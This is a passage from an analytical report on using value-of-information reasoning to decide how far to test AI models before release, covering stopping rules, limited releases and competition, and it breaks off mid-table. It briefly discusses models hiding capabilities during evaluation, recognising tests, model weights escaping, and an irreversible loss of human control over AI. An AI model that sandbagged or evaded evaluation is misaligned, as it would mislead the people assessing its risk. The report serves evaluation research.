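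An evaluation is proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues would judge this by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. By "sensitive" they mean that it picks up meaningful changes in performance, and by "specific" that it is closely tied to the risk in question. Neither term refers to error rates here. An evaluation is necessary if no other would be at least as effective while burdening the developer less. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information.

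The worked example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing evaluations test for this, each covering more of an attack than the last. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, shows the model the piece of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that still fails is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but evaluators have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym tests the whole process on the largest and most varied set of flaws, and appears to be the most expensive.

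Each of the three evaluations can be necessary, because each is the cheapest way to reach some level of effectiveness. A regulator might therefore require only HonestCyberEval at first, and BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

This approach is sensible as long as dangerous models rarely fail the easy test. If some models hid their ability, so that the screen in the example flagged 90% of dangerous models instead of 98%, its EVSI would fall from 16 units to 8. A regulator relying on a cheap first test should therefore require testers to make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do.

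Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure an evaluation's informational value and weigh it against its burden. They leave the balance to a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". EVSI is a possible answer because it puts both on the same scale, but a regulator would have to state and defend a probability of danger and the two losses.

The value-of-information rule would also sometimes lead to a different decision about whether to test. Proportionality concerns how much a test reveals about a risk, so a test could be suitable, necessary and balanced even if no result would change the regulator's decision. Under the value-of-information rule, that test would be worth nothing. Mougan and colleagues would keep moving up the ladder until evaluators were confident enough in their estimate of the risk, and they give considerable weight to the EU's precautionary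 principle as a reason to continue. Under the value-of-information rule, the regulator would stop sooner if the remaining doubt could not affect the decision. Their account of burden also does not separately count what the public loses while a safe model is held back, which is most of the burden in the running example.

### Dividing trials within one evaluation

Testers also have to choose how to divide a limited number of trials among the scenarios in an evaluation. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. It weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a task that only looks up information to 5 for an irreversible action.

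Their main method is a form of Thompson sampling. It keeps an estimate of how often the agent fails each task and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each trial, it randomly draws a plausible failure rate for each task, multiplies it by the task's weight, and picks the task with the highest product. Failure rates for tasks with few trials are very uncertain, so the method sometimes draws a high rate for one of these tasks and tests it again. For tasks with no trials yet, it estimates the failure rate from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment.

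With 50 trials, the adaptive method found 86% of the weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, while dividing the trials equally among tasks found 25%. Equal division used about a third of its trials on tasks that never failed in any recorded run. A much simpler rule, which usually picks the task with the highest weight multiplied by its failure rate so far, found 82%. The adaptive method's advantage over equal division shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 700 trials, the adaptive method found nearly everything, while equal division found 81%.

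These results come from one airline simulation, and the measure makes the adaptive methods look better than they are. It counts repeated failures on the same task, but a tenth repeat of a known failure is of almost no use in a release decision. The failure rate among the chosen trials would also overstate the agent's usual failure rate, because the method favors trials that are likely to fail. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a task with few trials should be treated as unexamined rather than safe. Adaptive testing is therefore good for finding reasons to stop a release, but a developer that is already restricting its model needs evidence that failures are rare.

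Running a benchmark's cheapest tasks first to save money is riskier than starting with a cheap screen. Huang and Shen (2026) point out in *ParEvalLayer* that the early results may then come from one narrow part of the benchmark. Their procedure requires testers to run enough tasks from every group, such as each software project or type of application, before drawing a conclusion.

### A second round and a third

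Suppose the developer has only the four-week test, runs it, and gets a clear result. The probability of danger falls to 2.4%, so the developer should release the model unless it learns something new. A second round could change that decision, because a flag would raise the probability to 16.5%.

This calculation assumes for now that the second round's errors are independent of the first's. Of every 830 models that pass the first round, 20 are dangerous. The second round flags 16 of them, avoiding a loss of 1,000 units each. It also wrongly flags 81 of the 810 safe models, losing 50 units each. The net gain is 11,950 units, so the EVSI is 14.4 per model. Waiting loses an expected 10.54 units and running the test costs 2, so the second round is only just worth running, with a net benefit of 1.86.

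If the first round is clear and the second ends in a flag, the developer should restrict the model and stop testing. The probability of danger is then 16.5%, and another round would be worth 4.6 units but cost 11. The developer should also stop if the first round ends in a flag, because a clear second round would only lower the probability from 47% to 16.5%, which is still too high for release.

If the model passes both rounds, the probability of danger is 0.55%. A flag in a third round would raise it to only 4.2%, which is below the action threshold, so the developer would release the model whatever the result. The third round's EVSI is therefore zero, and the delay would make running it a net loss of nearly 14 units. EVPI is still 5.5 because about one in 183 models that pass twice is dangerous, but another round of this test is too weak to change the decision.

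These figures use a loss of 50 units for restricting a safe model in every round. But 12 of those units have already been lost after the first four weeks, so wrongly flagging a safe model does less harm in later rounds. Accounting for this would raise the second round's net benefit to about 3 units and the third round's EVSI to 1.8, still far below that round's cost.

### When two tests have the same blind spots

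Assuming that two evaluations are independent tends to overstate how much the second one adds. They may use similar prompts, or the same methods of getting a model to show what it can do, and a model that recognises one as a test may well recognise the other. In those cases, the second evaluation is also likely to miss the dangerous models that passed the first.

If the second test catches only 40% of the dangerous models that passed the first, and still clears 90% of the safe ones, its EVSI falls from 14.4 to 4.8 units and its net benefit falls from 1.86 to −7.8. A developer who assumed the tests were independent would also be too confident after two clear results, because the probability of danger would be 1.6%, about three times the developer's estimate.

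To be worth its cost, the second test has to catch about 72% of the dangerous models that the first missed. It should be judged by this rate rather than by its sensitivity on dangerous models in general. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes a similar point about AI advice, that a signal's value on its own matters less than its value in combination with what the person already has. A test that catches 60% of dangerous models, independently of the first test, would be worth 9.6 units here, twice as much as one that catches 80% overall but only 40% of those that the first test missed.

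Overlap between tests can also help. If both tests tended to raise false alarms about the same safe models, the first test would already have screened out those models, and the second might clear 95% of the remaining safe ones. Its EVSI would then be 7.2 units, still well below its cost.

Evaluators could measure how often two tests miss the same flawed models by running both on a set of deliberately flawed models, such as the AuditBench collection, and recording which ones each test misses. They can't work out this overlap from each test's sensitivity alone. Until somebody has made that comparison, a developer should probably prefer a second test of a different kind, such as examining the model's internal workings after a conversation-based test.

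### Looking more than one step ahead

A developer that judges each round only by its own value can stop too early. After two clear results, a third round alone is worth nothing, because one flag would not stop the release. A third and fourth round planned together are worth about 3 units, because two flags would raise the probability of danger to 26%, which is enough to stop it. A dangerous model has a 64% chance of being flagged in both rounds, compared with 1% for a safe model.

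Stopping is still right in this case, because running and waiting would cost about 15 units even if the developer ran the fourth round only after a flag in the third. But if the tests cost 1 unit each and caused no delay because they overlapped with other work, the plan would cost about 1.1 units and be well worth following, though a developer that looked only one round ahead would miss it.

The effect is larger for weak tests. As noted earlier, a single test with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity is worth nothing at a prior of 10%. But two clear results from independent tests of this kind would lower the probability of danger to 2.7%, which is low enough for release.

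| Number of weak tests | EVSI of all of them together | Average per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 4.7 |

*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) calls this pattern an S-curve and finds it where single experiments are noisy. It recommends choosing the number of repeats with the highest average value, which is two in the table. This works only if the repeats are close to independent, which they would not be if they reused the same prompts.

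Economists have studied this effect since 1984, when Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that a small amount of information may be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that the effect disappears if the decision-maker can choose the form the information takes. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives an example. A little information is valuable even to a confident decision-maker if a single signal, however rare, would reverse the decision.

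Once a developer is fairly sure that its model is safe, it should look for tests that rarely flag a model but are conclusive when they do. After two clear results, for example, a test that catches only 20% of dangerous models but never flags a safe one would be worth 1.1 units, more than another round of the four-week test. A red team that has to demonstrate a working attack might come close to such a test, since it misses many dangerous models but rarely raises a false alarm.

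### Three rules for stopping

Testers can also stop partway through an evaluation. The oldest rule for this is the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945 for quality control. The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results so far, and stops with a flag when the product reaches an upper limit or with a clear result when it reaches a lower one. The limits follow approximately from the error rates that the tester is willing to accept:

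upper limit = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

lower limit = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

For a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the limits are 8 and 2/9. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model gives them to 0.5%. Each harmful answer doubles the product, and each harmless one lowers it by about 0.5%. The tester can clear the model after 299 prompts if no answers are harmful, and each harmful answer raises that number by about 138. Four harmful answers among the first 140 prompts are enough to flag the model. By Wald's approximations, which are slightly optimistic here, the test would take 700 to 750 prompts on average, compared with nearly 1,400 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

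Wald's limits don't account for the prior, so the test can reach a firm conclusion that is of no use to the developer. At a prior of 25%, for example, the developer would have to restrict the model even after a clear result.

A second rule is to stop when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that ends testing when the range of plausible scores is narrower than a width the tester has chosen, such as five percentage points, or has almost stopped shrinking. In safety tests that ask a model the same prompt repeatedly, Broadwater found that answers beyond the first 20 to 50 or so per prompt made the estimated failure rate only slightly more certain. After that, testers would usually learn more from new prompts.

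Precision is a poor guide to release when the harm is rare. By the rule of three, 60 harmless answers in a row put the harm rate below 5%, which might count as precise. But if a dangerous model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, the likelihood ratio of that result is 0.74, too high to change the developer's decision. Pilditch's software guards against this by requiring a range five times as narrow when the estimated rate is below 1%. By the same rough rule, that would take about 300 harmless answers, enough to distinguish 1% from 0.5% but not 0.1% from 0.05%.

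A developer can also have enough evidence to decide before it has a precise estimate. If six of the first 20 answers are harmful, the true rate could be from 12% to 54%, but the developer already knows not to release the model.

The third rule is to stop when the expected net benefit of continuing turns negative. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this rule to image classifiers. Testers check the classifier's least certain answers first, and stop when the chance that the next answer is wrong falls below the cost of checking it divided by the value of finding a fault. If finding a fault is worth 20 times the cost of a check, testers of one classifier would stop after checking 23.5% of the images and finding 79% of the faults. Their net gain would be 19% higher than if they had checked every image.

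The rule relies on faults becoming steadily rarer as testing goes on. When Shen and colleagues checked images in random order, the rule stopped almost at once, after a short run without faults. Even with the better ordering, stopping after 50 correct answers in a row gave a higher net gain than the rule. Both problems arise because the rule estimates the chance of a fault from the last few results, so a short run without faults should not be enough to end a test.

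A developer deciding whether to release a model would value an evaluation by how much it is expected to improve that decision, instead of assigning a value to each fault found. The developer would also consider plans that span several rounds, not only the next round. In the running example, testing under this rule stops after one flag or two clear results.

### Checking results as they come in

Stopping early requires different statistics from running a fixed number of trials. An ordinary significance test assumes that the tester chose the number in advance. If the tester keeps checking the result and can stop at any time, the test will eventually find a difference even if none exists. Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable then. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the tester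 stops. They also found that picking questions at random sometimes worked better than choosing them adaptively.

Value-of-information calculations avoid this problem because, as Pilditch notes, a Bayesian posterior does not depend on why the tester stopped. The posterior still depends on the prior and on a correct model of the data. In one of Pilditch's simulations, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

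In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used a method from clinical trials that sets a stricter standard of proof at each check to allow for repeated checking. They tried it with several stopping rules on the results of 206 models that handle both images and text. One rule stops testing when the score is known to within 2.5 points. Another, for a company deciding whether to replace its current model, stops once the new model is clearly at least two points better, or once further testing is unlikely to show that it is.

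*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to a release decision. The auditor searches for a failure mode, which is a type of case that makes up at least 5% of the total and on which the system performs below a set standard. The audit can end with a failure, a pass or no conclusion.

The auditor can report a failure as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can reliably pass a system before the auditor has used a budget set in advance. In the running example, all the loss from delay comes from safe models that the test clears, and those models must go through the full audit. Finding failures early therefore saves some of the cost of running the test but doesn't reduce the loss from holding back safe models.

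A pass is also only as reliable as the auditor's search. In simulations where the system had a planted weakness on chemistry questions, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed the system, while an auditor who already knew where to look could find the weakness in 15 to 25 observations.

| Work | When testing stops | Measured result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilditch | The score is precise or has stopped becoming more so | 57–97% of trials saved | How well does a model score? |
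| Arviv and colleagues | The score is known to within 2.5 points | 80% of examples saved | How well does a model score? |
| Arviv and colleagues | A two-point improvement is clear or unlikely | 37% of examples saved | Should a company replace its model? |
| Huang and Shen | The evidence favours one agent, or the budget runs out | 75–85% of tasks saved on three benchmarks, 10% on another | Which of two agents scores higher? |
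| Shen and colleagues | The next check costs more than it is worth | 69–91% of checks saved, with 16–35% of faults missed | Is it worth looking for more faults? |
| Zhou and colleagues | The auditor finds a failure, or passes the system after the planned budget | Failures found in as few as 20 observations | Does a system pass an audit? |

Pilditch, Broadwater, and Hsu and Shekhar answer questions about measurement. Arviv and colleagues' replacement rule and Huang and Shen's procedure lead to decisions about which system performs better, not whether one is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues come closest to the question of whether to release a model, although a weakness that affects 5% of cases is far more common than the harms that usually worry developers. None of these methods uses the probability that a model is dangerous, or the losses from releasing a dangerous model or restricting a safe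 one.

The number of examples that can be skipped also varies. Ling and colleagues note in their survey that comparing models with similar scores may require almost the full benchmark. Arviv and colleagues usually needed all the examples to separate two models less than 1.2 points apart. Huang and Shen could not settle enough comparisons on one benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, even with 95% of the tasks.

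These methods can still shorten a worthwhile round. If early stopping cut each round in the running example from four weeks to two, with the same error rates, the second round's net benefit would rise from 1.86 to about 7.1 units. With the shared blind spots described above, the shorter second round would still have a net loss of about 2.5 units.

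## Learning from a limited release instead of a further test

Some facts about a model appear only when people use it. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, for example, the worst forecast of how often a model would misbehave was about 21 times too low. Real users make requests that testers did not think of and connect the model to unfamiliar software. They also far outnumber testers. If a service handled a million conversations a day and sent 5% of them to a new model, the developer would have 1.4 million conversations to examine after four weeks. If none was harmful, the developer could use the rule of three to put the harm rate below about one in 470,000, provided that it would have noticed any harm.

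In a limited release, the developer gives a model to some users, watches what happens, and then decides whether to release the model to everyone or withdraw it. A limited release has an EVSI like any other test, but that value has to be weighed against the real harm a dangerous model can do during the experiment.

### Comparing a limited release with a laboratory test

Suppose the developer in the running example, who starts with a 10% probability that its model is dangerous, could release the model to 5% of users for four weeks instead of running the four-week laboratory test. Suppose also that a dangerous model does harm in proportion to the number of people who have it, and does it quickly, because anyone who wants to misuse it acts at once. A dangerous model would then do 50 units of harm (5% of 1,000), so the expected harm is 10% of that, or 5 units.

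The release also recovers some benefit. A safe model provides 3 units a week when everyone has it, so 5% of users would get 0.6 units over the four weeks. With a 90% chance that the model is safe, the expected benefit is 0.54 units. Before counting that benefit, the expected loss from waiting is the same as in the laboratory test, 9.72 units. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that watching the users costs nothing.

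| Plan | EVSI | Cost of running and waiting | Expected harm during the trial | Benefit recovered | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 20.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Limited release, same error rates | 20.5 | 9.7 | 5 | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| Limited release, sensitivity of 90% | 30.5 | 9.7 | 5 | 0.54 | 16.3 |

If the limited release is no better than the laboratory test at telling dangerous models from safe ones, the developer should choose the laboratory test. If real use raises the sensitivity from 80% to 90%, the limited release is much better. The two plans are equally good when the limited release has a sensitivity of about 82.5%, so even a small improvement in detection would justify the extra harm.

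The result depends on when the harm occurs and who gets into the trial. If a dangerous model caused harm evenly over 17 weeks, as assumed earlier for a model already in use, the expected harm in the first four weeks would be only 1.2 units. The limited release would then have a net benefit of 10.1 and beat the laboratory test without being any more accurate. But if people intending harm were twice as likely as others to get into the trial, the expected harm would be 10 units and the net benefit only 1.3.

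A developer can reduce the harm from a limited release by admitting only vetted users, but their use is unlikely to show what a criminal would do with the model. Such a release is better suited to finding out whether the model deceives its users or exceeds its permissions, which it might do with anyone.

A smaller trial also does less harm. Each additional percentage point of users lowers the net benefit by about 0.89 units, so if a release to 1% of users provided as much information as a release to 5%, its net benefit would be 9.9 units at the laboratory's error rates. A trial with 90% sensitivity could include up to about 13% of users before the laboratory test became the better choice.

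None of this applies if the developer cannot withdraw the model. Anyone who receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them and pass them on, so releasing the weights to 5% of users is in effect a full release. The developer may learn that the model is dangerous but cannot withdraw it, so the information has no value for this decision. The expected loss is 100 units, compared with 45 for restriction, so the limited release has a net benefit of −55.

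Even a hosted model might escape, for instance if a thief copied the weights during the trial. If an escape had the same consequences as a full release, the limited release with a sensitivity of 90% would be better than the laboratory test only when the chance of an escape was below about 11%. That chance should include only the risk added by the trial, since a thief could also steal a model during private testing.

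### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the general principle in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when later information might show that it was worth more untouched. Because development cannot be reversed and preservation leaves both choices open, they showed that a slightly higher expected return is not enough to justify development, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that people who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

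The running example shows how large this value can be. Suppose a free test result, with the usual error rates, will arrive in four weeks whatever the developer does. If the developer releases the weights now, the result comes too late to matter, and the expected loss is 1,000*p*. If it waits, it restricts the model after a flag and releases it after a clear result. A missed dangerous model still loses 1,000 units, a wrongly flagged safe model loses 50, and a cleared safe model loses 12 because of the delay. The two choices are equal when

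1,000*p* = 200*p* + (5 + 10.8)(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 1.9%.

| Situation | Highest prior at which the developer should release now |
|---|---|
| No more evidence is coming | 4.8% |
| Evidence is coming in four weeks, and the release is irreversible | 1.9% |
| Evidence is coming in four weeks, and the developer can withdraw the model | 5.9% |

At a prior of 1.9%, releasing the model has an expected gain of about 30 units over restricting it permanently. An irreversible release therefore has to beat permanent restriction by at least that much. If no evidence were coming, any gain would be enough. The last row assumes that harm is spread evenly over 17 weeks. Its value is slightly above the ordinary action threshold because the developer commits to only four weeks of use.

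Restricting a model can also do irreversible harm. Releasing a useful medical model a month later doesn't help patients who died in the meantime, and a model that finds security flaws is less useful after attackers have found the same flaws. If four weeks of waiting destroyed 30 of the 50 units of benefit instead of 12, the highest prior for an irreversible release would rise from 1.9% to 3.8%. The developer should compare what each choice, including waiting, would permanently rule out.

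Option value also depends on a willingness to use the option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the idea to companies deciding whether to adopt AI, and repeats a warning from earlier research that a series of decisions is a true option only if the downside is limited and there is a meaningful choice later. A limited release with a fixed date for general release doesn't meet the second condition, because the later decision has already been made. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost.

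### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Whether a society should slow down a new technology to learn about its dangers depends on how people learn about them. They may learn by waiting while research progresses, or by using the technology. Economists have modeled AI under each assumption and reached different conclusions.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers by waiting, and that adopting it early provides no extra information. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The disaster becomes apparent at the same rate however many sectors have switched. If it happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that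 secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it was clear that the models harmed learning.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year, and after *t* years without one

odds of a disaster = starting odds × e^(−λ*t*).

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage and speeding up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, λ is 5%, and half of the sectors that adopt the technology cannot later abandon it. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

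In this case, faster progress calls for slower adoption if the potential damage would exceed the technology's output, because that damage grows with the technology's abilities. If the damage is smaller, faster progress favours faster adoption.

The long delays also reflect slow learning. A year without a disaster is equivalent to a clear test result with a likelihood ratio of e^(−0.05), or 0.95. The developer in the running example needs a ratio below 0.45 to change its decision, so it would have to wait about 16 years. A developer that could get the same evidence from a four-week test would have little reason to wait that long.

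In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans assumes the opposite, that harms come to light through real-world use, so delay postpones the discovery of harm as well as the harm itself. Gans finds that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, because people can then discover harms and react to them sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something and justify experiments in a few sectors, but leave this to future work.

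Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model such an experiment directly. A developer can release an algorithm to some of the population in one period and use what it learns to decide whether to release it to everyone in the next. If *s* is the share of people in the trial and *k* is the share needed to be sure of learning something, the chance of learning is

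(*s*/*k*)^α, with α below 1.

The first participants therefore add the most information. When the expected harm from full release exceeds the expected benefit, the best size for the trial is

*s* = *k* × (αΛ/*k*)^(1/(1 − α)), or *k* if that is smaller.

Here Λ is the expected gain from having the information, divided by the expected net harm of a trial that included everyone. In the running example, with a sensitivity of 90%, the gain is about 20.8 units and the harm about 89.2, so Λ is 0.23. Suppose α is one half. If including 5% of users would guarantee a result, the developer should include all 5%. If it would take 20%, the developer should include only about 7% and accept a 42% chance of learning nothing. Trying to guarantee a result can therefore be a mistake when the trial itself is harmful.

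Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator would choose a smaller trial than the developer would, because the regulator counts harm to everyone and the developer is assumed to be more optimistic. A developer that counts only its own losses may also skip a trial that the regulator would want.

A tax on harm would not fully solve this problem, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and so is not deterred enough. The regulator could correct the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would have a reason to overstate its pessimism. Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend that the regulator decide whether to require a trial, then use the results to allow a general release or order a withdrawal. The regulator would not need to know the developer's beliefs, but it would have to trust its own estimate of the risk, because Guerreiro and colleagues use that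 estimate to judge every outcome. A regulator that was too pessimistic would require needless trials and still count them as a success.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. A company learns as it expands a technology and also as time passes, and what it learns one way can change the meaning of what it learned the other way. In the model, expansion is irreversible, and the company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to gamble, either because others bear much of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains.

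The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself given its own information, and updates it as evidence arrives. The regulator then does at least as well as if it had controlled the technology itself. If a company stays below the cap despite its taste for risk, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to wait for more evidence, and both are also good reasons for society to hold back. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy that both provides the same worst-case guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

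| Work | How people learn | Can they reverse the release or adoption? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Often not, once a disaster has happened | Adopt gradually, and more slowly if a fast-improving technology could do great damage |
| Gans | By doing | The case for speed is clearest if they can | Adopt faster to find harms sooner |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | By doing, in a trial | Yes, except in a special case | Hold a trial if full release looks harmful on present evidence |
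| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both | No | Cap each expansion and adjust the cap as evidence arrives |

The main disagreement is whether holding back a technology also delays learning about its dangers. The answer probably depends on the danger. By waiting, a developer may learn whether outside researchers have found a better way to detect deception, but it will not learn how millions of people would come to depend on its particular model. Reversibility also varies, since a company can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall published weights or undo a change in how schools teach.

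The case for a trial seems stronger than the case for waiting when a model is hosted and its remaining risks come mainly from ordinary use, but the case for waiting is stronger when the weights will be published. A speed limit fits both cases, but Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where to set it. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

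### When waiting is dangerous

Most of these models treat waiting as safe but expensive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does not. It is about the pace of AI development rather than the release of one model, and the catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger comes from each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. The rest comes from operating the current model and lasts as long as that model runs. Pausing development stops only the danger from further advances.

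Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. A short pause, after which development continues as before, saves

*mA* − *w*

of cumulative hazard per month. Here *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of running the current model. A pause is worthwhile only if the first term is larger.

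In Gan's main scenario, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. Pausing for a month at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, out of a total of 1.386. By month 15.9, a pause adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little later hazard left for the new knowledge to reduce.

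The scenario's main numbers, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10% for comparable risks. If every hazard were smaller by the same factor and research were just as productive, a pause would save less, but it would stop being worthwhile at the same date. That date depends much more on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

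Slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe if researchers learn nothing more about safety in the extra time. One rule in the scenario cuts the computing power for capability research so far that development takes 30 months instead of 18. With no gain in safety knowledge, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous models. An early one-year pause lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. That benefit could disappear if very rapid advances were disproportionately risky.

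Waiting for a test result can be dangerous in the same way if the developer keeps running a model internally that it would otherwise shut down. In the running example, if a dangerous model did more than about 22 units of harm a week, the expected harm during the wait would outweigh the laboratory test's net benefit.

### Early access for defenders

A limited release can also reduce the harm from a later general release, if the people who can prevent that harm get the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility for models that can find flaws in software. Software makers can use such a model to find and fix the flaws, while attackers can use it to exploit them. The paper assumes that the model has already passed the developer's test for release and examines who should get access and when.

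The developer can give defenders the new model a chosen number of weeks before everyone else, release it to both sides at once, or withhold it from both. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only need to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. Each week, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on the model it has.

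The estimates for two Anthropic models show why a head start helps defenders. With Claude Mythos Preview, defenders need about 10 weeks on average to send out a patch for a single flaw, while attackers need about 7 to build an exploit. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, attackers need nearly 12. Attackers are therefore ahead if both sides get Mythos at the same time, but defenders are slightly ahead if they get it while attackers still have only Opus 4.6.

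Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for four successive steps between models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. For each step, they solved the game 150 times, varying the estimated capabilities at random. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the step. The median head start was between 11 and 25 weeks, and early access reduced the frequency of attacks by 14% to 41% compared with a simultaneous release.

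The draws behind these percentages vary only the capability estimates, so they do not show that early access has an 80% to 95% chance of being the right policy. The estimates come from GPT-5.1, which played five imaginary security experts and converted benchmark scores into weekly chances of success. If all five shared a mistaken idea about how benchmarks relate to real attacks, varying their estimates around the average would not reveal it.

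The cost of delay is also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they chose a value that made the length of the head start a real choice. For the Mythos release, early access was best at every cost they tried, but the best length changed with the cost and the number of flaws. At the chosen cost, it was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. The paper therefore supports giving some head start more strongly than it supports any particular length.

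The most questionable assumption is that attackers stay one model behind for the whole period, which requires that no one leaks the new model and no rival developer releases a similar one. If attackers got a model as good as Mythos after four weeks, they would need only about 8 weeks on average to build an exploit, again less than the defenders' 10. Planning a long head start is therefore of little use if attackers are likely to get a similar model before it ends.

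The game also treats all defenders as one player with full access. Real programmes have to choose their partners, and software makers left out would face better-equipped attackers after the general release without time to prepare. The game also favours defenders by assuming they can see exactly how far the attackers have got. Landolt and colleagues argue that this assumption does not affect the choice of policy, because the protection comes from the difference in capability.

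Nobody in the game learns whether the model is dangerous, so the benefits it describes are separate from those of a limited release as an experiment. A single programme could provide both. Suppose the trial in the running example gave defenders access early enough to prevent a quarter of the harm from any dangerous model that the developer later released by mistake. At the laboratory's error rates, there is a 2% chance of such a mistake, so early access would prevent 2% × 250 = 5 units of expected harm, as much as the trial is expected to cause.

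## How competitors change the value of a test

A head start for defenders is useful only until a rival releases a similar model. Rivals also affect the value of an evaluation in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can increase the losses from waiting for the result, and they can reduce the harm that holding the model back would prevent.

In the running example, a delay loses 3 units a week if the model is safe. Suppose customers who can't get the model sign up with a rival and stay there, so that the developer loses 6 units a week. The expected loss from a four-week delay then doubles to 19.44 units. The test is worth 20.5 units and costs 2 units to run, so its net benefit after the delay is −0.94 units and the developer should not run it. The higher loss from delay is a reason to decide now, but the developer should still restrict the model, because at a 10% probability of danger restriction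 has a lower expected loss than release.

The public may lose much less from the delay than the developer does. If customers get a similar service from the rival, most of the 6 units are sales that moved to it, and a regulator would count only what users lose.

### Harm that restraint can still prevent

Suppose a rival is five weeks away from releasing a model that would help criminals as much as the developer's own. If the developer's model is dangerous and would do its harm evenly over 17 weeks, restricting it would prevent only the first five weeks of harm, or about 30%. The rest would happen anyway, so the developer should leave it out when comparing release with restriction.

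Releasing a dangerous model then adds 300 units of harm instead of 1,000. Without a test, release has an expected loss of 30 and restriction one of 45, so release becomes the better choice. With a test, the developer would restrict after a flag and release after a clear result, with an expected loss of 2% × 300 + 9% × 50 = 10.5. EVSI is therefore 30 − 10.5 = 19.5 units, almost as much as before.

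If restriction would prevent only 5% of the harm, releasing a dangerous model adds 50 units of harm. Even if the test flags the model, releasing it has an expected loss of 23.5, compared with 26.5 for restricting it. The developer should therefore release the model whatever the result, so EVSI is zero.

| Share of harm that restriction would prevent | Best act without the test | EVSI | Expected net benefit |
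|---|---|---|---|
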